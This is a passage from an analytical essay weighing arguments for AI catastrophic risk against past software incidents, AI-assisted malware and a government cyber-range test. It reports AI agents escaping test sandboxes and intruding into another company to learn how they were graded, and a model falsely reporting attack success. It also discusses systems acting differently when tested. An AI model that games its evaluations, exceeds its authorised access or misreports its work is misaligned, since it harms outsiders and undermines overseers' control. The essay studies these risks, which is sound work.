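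He is concerned about systems that meet three conditions:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and their environment.

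A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in making its plans. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Thermostats and forest fires don't plan at all. Neither does a language model that writes a good business plan for someone, unless it is using the plan to choose its own actions.

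Slammer, Knight's router and the execution algorithm of 2010 meet none of these conditions. Slammer broke into machines faster than any human hacker could, but it used a single flaw that a person had found. A recommender comes closer to advanced capability, since no human editor could predict the reactions of millions of people one by one. But predicting clicks differs from persuading people, and the experiments on real feeds found little or no effect on political attitudes. An ordinary recommender also makes no plans and has no representation of the company that could switch it off.

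*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that strategic awareness requires a system to know that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A system that can tell the difference could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. None of the programs in these cases had this information, so we can't learn from them how to test a system that has it.

People who share Carlsmith's worry therefore conclude that the cases understate the danger. He counts unintended power-seeking as high-impact only if it causes about a trillion dollars of damage in total, a hundred times the White House's rough estimate for NotPetya. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He describes these figures as subjective and unstable.

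The ability to plan can prevent some kinds of software accidents. A router that represented Knight's losses and chose its actions to avoid them would have stopped within a minute or so. A Morris worm that predicted the overload it would cause would have spread more slowly. But planning can also create a different danger, that a system might work against the people trying to stop it. The cases provide plenty of evidence about accidents but almost none about this danger, so the argument for it has to come from elsewhere.

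That argument relies mainly on the claim that power helps with almost any goal. Grace doubts that useful AI will pursue its goals so single-mindedly. She imagines systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. Such systems would forecast sales and plan strategy, but they wouldn't seize every opportunity to increase profits, because no one designed them to. She notes that employers often prefer staff who reliably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Companies may want the same from AI, though a competitor could gain by using a system that follows fewer rules.

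### From worms to intelligent malware

A more direct argument from these cases to advanced AI starts with people who want to do harm. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) sorts dangerous systems by when and why they became dangerous. The causes are deliberate design, mistakes, the environment, and changes the system made to itself, and he considers the first the most important problem. He argues that viruses and worms already do harm without intelligence, so an "Artificially Intelligent Virus" with the abilities of a truly intelligent system would be "unquestionably disastrous".

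Yampolskiy's argument doesn't require a machine with goals of its own. He quotes Searle's remark about robots that a person has programmed to kill. When somebody is building a system to be dangerous, it is weak to reply, as sceptics often do, that a predicted danger depends on how engineers build the system and may never appear.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because defenders can use intelligent software too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Google has used language models to find flaws in open-source programs, so that people can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. An attack might still succeed against the many computer owners who are slow to install the fixes.

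The extrapolation is more convincing about one particular limit, that a worm like Slammer runs out of machines with the flaw it uses. A short forum post, *Nonsuperintelligent AI threat*, imagines a virus that can read the programs on a computer and work out how to break into them, but has no other intelligence. Such a virus would not have to wait for a person to find the next flaw. Suppose each flaw opens 2% of all machines, and that having one flaw makes a machine no more or less likely to have another. Then 35 flaws would open

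1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

of them. The real share would be lower, because a machine with one unpatched flaw often has several, and because owners would be patching while the virus was searching.

The malware that researchers described in 2025 was much more modest. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on LameHug, a program it linked to Russian military intelligence. LameHug used a language model on an outside service to write the commands it ran on a victim's computer. In August the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first ransomware to use AI, PromptLock, which turned out to be a research prototype from New York University. In November Google described PromptFlux, an experimental program that called Google's language model, Gemini, to rewrite its code and so avoid detection. The rewriting feature was unfinished, and Google saw no sign that the program could break into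 anything.

LameHug, PromptFlux and PromptLock differ from WannaCry because their developers left some decisions to a model, which could adapt its answer to the particular machine. PromptFlux would also have adapted to a countermeasure if it had worked. None of the three chose its own aims or planned a campaign. A sceptic can also point out that LameHug and PromptFlux relied on outside models and would stop working properly if the provider cut them off. PromptLock doesn't have this weakness, because it used a freely available model that people can run on their own machines.

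Language models had already done more when people ran them as agents. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. It estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, Claude's reports of success were sometimes false, and only a few of the attacks succeeded.

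### Breaking into a simulated company

A stronger test came a year later from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that evaluates advanced models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's models have now broken into a much better protected network without human help.

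AISI spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Its earlier test networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but this one did not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the purpose was to see whether models could find and use a way in by themselves. The testers told the models to gain administrative control of one part of the network, but not how to do it.

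Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A perfect record over 12 runs would happen less than 5% of the time if the true success rate were below 78%, so luck is a poor explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

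The conditions made the task easier than a real attack in several ways. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions that the public uses.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI responding to the attack.
- One set of Windows protections was off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches issued since September.
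- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services on which most organisations rely.

AISI also thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

The test is good evidence of planning. The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. The test is weaker evidence of adaptation, because the models got past obstacles but nobody changed the defences while they worked. It leaves open whether these models could keep going against a competent security team that had noticed them.

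AISI's result supports OpenAI's judgment that both models have reached the level of hacking ability it calls "Critical". Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach this level by devising and carrying out new strategies against well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal. This comes close to Carlsmith's first condition, since his list of powerful abilities includes hacking, but he also requires a system to outperform the best humans. The models clearly met the planning condition. The test did not require strategic awareness, because the objective lay entirely inside one simulated network.

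The testers supplied the goal and removed the safeguards, so a sceptic can argue that the models were only tools. That would satisfy Searle, but it is less help to someone who says that software without grounding can't act effectively in the world. If the models understood the network they were attacking, by the definition used here, then software trained largely on text can understand something outside a conversation. If they didn't, then a system can plan and carry out a difficult break-in without understanding, and its lack of understanding is a poor safeguard.

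### Agents that left their tests

In the incidents that drew the most attention earlier in 2026, AI agents left their test environments and entered other systems, though no one had asked them to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents, and in the best-known case the agents did it to find out how OpenAI was grading them, according to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

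This is better evidence than the AISI test about whose goal the AI was pursuing. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well on its test, but it did not want them to attack another company for the answers. Much like the AI in the boat-racing game, the agents pursued a proxy, the score, in a way their developers had not intended. Unlike that AI, they acted in the real world and harmed other people. They also seem to have acted on information that they were being evaluated, which is part of the awareness that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* describes. No one has shown that they were trying to gain lasting power.

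Sceptics object to the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents up to early September and calls the word an anthropomorphism that obscures the important issues. Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, also rejects the word but accepts that these systems pose risks. The sceptics have a point, because "rogue" suggests rebellion, and an agent that cheats on a test is still pursuing the goal its developers gave it, which is a high score. But a company harmed by an agent has much the same problem whichever word people use.

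The incidents also bear on the claim that people notice and correct faults. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face, the company that the OpenAI agents entered, detected and contained the intrusion. But the institute's 2025 exercises, which simulated a loss of control at an AI company, showed that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

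It is less clear how quickly OpenAI noticed. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked why detection had taken so long and whether OpenAI had learned of the incident from Hugging Face. It also pointed out that the incident would not have triggered the reporting rules in the AI laws of California, Illinois or New York. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that by mid-September, details of many other instances had come out within two weeks. Some of these had happened before the Hugging Face intrusion, so people had been slow to notice them or to tell anyone.

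OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope its users have authorised. That supports the sceptics' expectation that companies fix faults. But GPT-6 Astra also broke into Zero Energy, which its predecessor could not do. A fault that remains in a more capable model may do more damage, even if it appears less often.

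These incidents weaken the sceptics' argument about testing. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a badly behaved system would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. These agents did fail at that stage, but they harmed outsiders in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that agents trained to maximize a single measure over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world. The Hugging Face incident is evidence against this, at least for hacking.

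### What carries over

Some features of the old cases, such as speed, don't depend on narrowness or a lack of planning, so they are more likely to recur with advanced AI. The Belfer Center essay says that automating an activity such as share trading turns it into something different, because programs act faster than people can follow. Yampolskiy likewise warns that even a well-designed system may be risky if it acts faster than people can respond. But more intelligent systems aren't always faster. The number of machines infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed most of a day to get into one network. A security team that noticed the Astra attack would have had time to react, but perhaps not if a thousand copies had been attacking different networks.

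Identical copies also share their faults. Suppose a thousand hospitals use different programs, and each program makes a serious mistake on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. On a typical day, about ten hospitals will have trouble. If they all use the same program and the same conditions trigger its mistake everywhere, the average is still ten a day, but all thousand fail together on one day in a hundred. Other hospitals can take the patients from ten, but not from a thousand. WannaCry did something like this to machines that shared a flaw in Windows, and many organisations now rely on the same few AI models.

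A faulty measure can do more harm when a system is better at raising it. That was the concern with recommenders. The agents that tried to find out how their test was graded are a clearer example than any feed, because the people who set the measure plainly did not want the result. But a test is easier to fix than a measure that a company's revenue depends on. OpenAI had good reason to stop its agents from cheating, whereas a media company may lose money by changing its ranking.

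Finally, programs can interact in ways nobody designed. Yampolskiy notes that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each is safe alone. Someone who tested the mutual fund's 2010 algorithm and a high-frequency trader's program separately, under ordinary conditions, would probably have found nothing wrong with either.
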